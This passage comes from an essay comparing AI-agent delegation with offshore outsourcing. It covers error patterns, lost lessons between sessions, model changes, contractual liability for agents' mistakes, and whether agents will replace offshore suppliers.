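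But shared mistakes are also easier to find. A manager who checks ten of the clerks' payslips at random has only about a 40% chance of seeing one of the 50 errors, whereas checking any one of the agents' payslips is enough to find their mistake. Consistent errors are therefore less of a problem than scattered ones if the client checks a few results before using the rest, but far worse if it checks none.

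The manager still has to check the right cases. If the misreading affects only nurses who change hospitals mid-shift, a random sample will probably miss it, whether clerks or agents do the work. Copies of an agent also don't always behave identically, as the mixed results on a third of METR's tasks show.

### Forgotten lessons and changing models

Agents can cause the kind of trouble that staff turnover caused at FINANCE, even though they don't resign. Spinellis notes that an agent doesn't normally keep dependable memories of past work or grow into a role as an employee does. The client may have to teach an agent the same lesson again in the next session unless somebody saves it in a file.

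When an agent starts work without memory of earlier sessions, written lessons are much easier to recover than after staff turnover at a supplier, because the agent can read last month's notes in seconds. The loss is greater for knowledge that people gain through experience and never write down, such as which of a client's departments tends to understate its deadlines.

An agent's provider can also change or replace the model. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* lists unannounced changes in behaviour, pricing, availability and data handling among the risks of depending on a model that someone else controls. FINANCE's suppliers also moved people off its projects, but the project manager on INTERCHANGE could at least read the replacements' CVs.

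When a client learns that a model has changed, it could test the new one by rerunning, say, 20 finished jobs and comparing the results with the work it accepted before. If each comparison takes 15 minutes, this takes five hours. Unannounced changes are harder to deal with because the client doesn't know when to run the test, so it would have to rerun some of the jobs regularly.

It is hard to get a model's rapid improvements without unwanted changes. A client that sticks to one version, where the maker allows this, knows better what to expect but misses the next version's gains. In *AI agents*, Mottau and McNamara, lawyers at the Australian firm Allens, advise clients to arrange a fallback in case a supplier's agents fail or become unavailable, and to settle in advance who owns the agents when the contract ends. Settling ownership matters most when the supplier has trained an agent on the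 client's data, because the client could otherwise lose much of what the agent learned from that data.

An agent also has no equivalent of the supplier's staff who worked at the client's office and picked up its unstated requirements. Spinellis adds that an agent is often unlikely to hesitate, object or notice that a formally correct instruction makes no sense in the organisation. However, he is comparing the agent with a conscientious employee. The suppliers' staff at FINANCE seldom objected either, so a client may lose less of this scrutiny by replacing a supplier with an agent than by replacing its own employees.

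### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

When a supplier delivers bad work, the client can withhold payment, demand a refund or sue. These threats give the supplier a reason to be careful. With an AI agent, the client's options depend on whether it hired a supplier that uses the agent or uses the agent directly.

A client that hires a supplier still has somebody to hold responsible, as the Australian government had with Deloitte, but the contract has to cover the agent's mistakes. Mottau and McNamara think older outsourcing agreements are unlikely to deal with AI properly, and say some suppliers may already use it under contracts that don't mention it. They advise clients to define in the contract who is responsible for an agent's errors and to require a record of which decisions the agent made.

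They also warn about the AI company's own terms, which suppliers often try to pass on to the client. These terms may undercut what the client has negotiated. Suppose a bank's contract entitles it to up to a million dollars if the supplier's work causes a loss. If an appendix applies the AI company's terms to anything an agent produces, and those terms limit compensation to the $200 subscription fee, the bank may recover only $200 for the same mistake.

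A client that uses an agent directly has no supplier to turn to. Any claim depends on the client's agreement with the AI company, and a small firm is unlikely to have much say in the terms. It may also be hard to prove that the agent was at fault. If the agent opened a confidential file because the brief didn't forbid it, the AI company can reasonably blame the client.

The delegation rule can be used to estimate what a supplier's compensation for errors is worth. In the 8-hour job, the client's expected loss from missed errors was 3.6 hours. A supplier that reliably paid for half of that loss would save the client 1.8 hours on average, so the client should be willing to pay that supplier more than it pays for an equally good agent, by up to the cost of 1.8 hours of its own time. When errors cause large losses, compensation may be worth more than the agent's entire price advantage, but it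 covers only the errors that somebody discovers.

### Delegation as an ordinary management decision

Spinellis describes many of these risks but doesn't conclude that firms should avoid agents. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* argues that delegating to an agent is a management decision like any other, one that depends on the task, the controls and who remains accountable. Much of the resistance to AI delegation resembles a moral panic, in which people judge a new technology by its most alarming failures and discount its benefits.

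An old law required a person with a red flag to walk in front of a motor car. The law looks absurd now, but cars did turn out to be dangerous, and road crashes kill about a million people a year. Spinellis wants firms to identify and reduce the particular harms of AI agents instead of rejecting the technology.

Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 after its managers delegated badly. Nick Leeson effectively controlled both the trading and the office that was supposed to record and check it, so he could hide his losses until they destroyed the bank. The inquiry blamed management for failing to understand the activity, separate the two duties or act on warnings, rather than blaming delegation itself.

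Separating duties makes sense for agents too, but a second copy of the same model does not provide an independent check if both copies overlook the same errors.

Spinellis would let agents search, summarise, draft, test and make changes when failures have a limited impact and a competent person can review the result. The exceptions are substantial:

- final responsibility for safety-critical decisions
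- employment and legal judgements
- irreversible financial transactions
- important work whose quality nobody in the organisation can assess
- thinking that the organisation wants its own people to learn

Most of this sensible list would apply to an outside supplier too. A firm that can't judge security work has a problem whether it hires a consultant or uses an agent. But the list understates how much delegating to AI differs from outsourcing. Spinellis recommends delegating tasks that are reversible and can be checked objectively. Firms have long outsourced work that meets neither condition, such as strategic advice, and relied on the supplier's reputation, professional standards and fear of being sued. Where an agent lacks those safeguards, a firm that follows this advice would delegate less to agents than it does to suppliers.

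The essay offers no data on how often agents fail. Its case for ordinary management would be weaker if the usual controls worked badly on agents. For example, a review step achieves little if reviewers approve everything because they have too much to read.

### Will agents replace offshore suppliers?

Some managers think the comparison with outsourcing will soon matter less because agents will do the suppliers' work. Lexi Reese, the head of Lanai, told LeadDev in January 2026 that she thinks of "agent shore as the new offshore". In her view, companies used to ask where to hire and now ask whether some work needs staff at all. She sees the most success at companies that treat AI as labour rather than a tool.

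Patrick Husting, a software developer and entrepreneur, hired offshore developers for 15 years but now does without them. He used a coding agent to rewrite the ride-tracking feature of his app for horse riders in a different programming framework. By his account, the job should have taken him weeks, but the agent got almost everything right on the first try. "It completely gets rid of offshore," he said. When a developer he had worked with for ten years asked about new projects, Husting had none to offer, and the developer replied that he thought AI had replaced him.

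Husting's experience is good evidence of what an agent can do for a client who already knows the work. He had written the app himself, so he could explain it, try each version and see immediately whether it recorded a ride correctly. He didn't have to deal with a business department that had forgotten its own rules, and a fault would have annoyed some riders but not stopped anyone's pay. He also said success depends on having a person who is good with code from end to end. Many firms hired offshore suppliers because they had too few people like that.

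He would probably never have paid anyone to convert the whole app, because the app doesn't make much money. So some of the work agents do is new work, not work taken from suppliers.

Hiring data show a shift in offshore software work but no collapse. Lauren Thomas, an economist at the employment platform Deel, told LeadDev that technology companies were hiring fewer offshore developers for general work and more for building AI, though the AI jobs were still a very small share of the total. The total number of software jobs was growing, while the share going offshore was falling or flat. Her figures come from a single platform and predate the current models, and we can't tell from them whether AI caused the fall.

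Some firms still hire offshore teams for what those teams have learned elsewhere. Sam Clemens, who runs the software company Reprise, chose a team in Ukraine and Poland to build the AI infrastructure for Reprise's product because the team had already done similar work for other clients and made its mistakes there. An agent may have extensive general knowledge of such systems, but it usually won't have built one from start to finish at another company and learned what went wrong.

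Suppliers can also use agents themselves. Mottau and McNamara describe hybrid arrangements in which agents do much of the work, while the supplier's staff monitor it and handle cases that need human contact. This is disrupting the usual contracts, because a supplier that charges for its staff's hours earns less when agents take over the work. Mottau and McNamara see growing interest in contracts that share the savings between client and supplier, but warn that either side may try to exploit loopholes in the formula for dividing them.

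For a client like FINANCE, a supplier of this kind could be more attractive than an agent on its own, because it could send somebody to sit with the business department and FINANCE could hold it responsible. Husting needed neither. Agents are therefore likely to replace offshore suppliers most in work that the client understands and can check easily, and where mistakes would do little harm.
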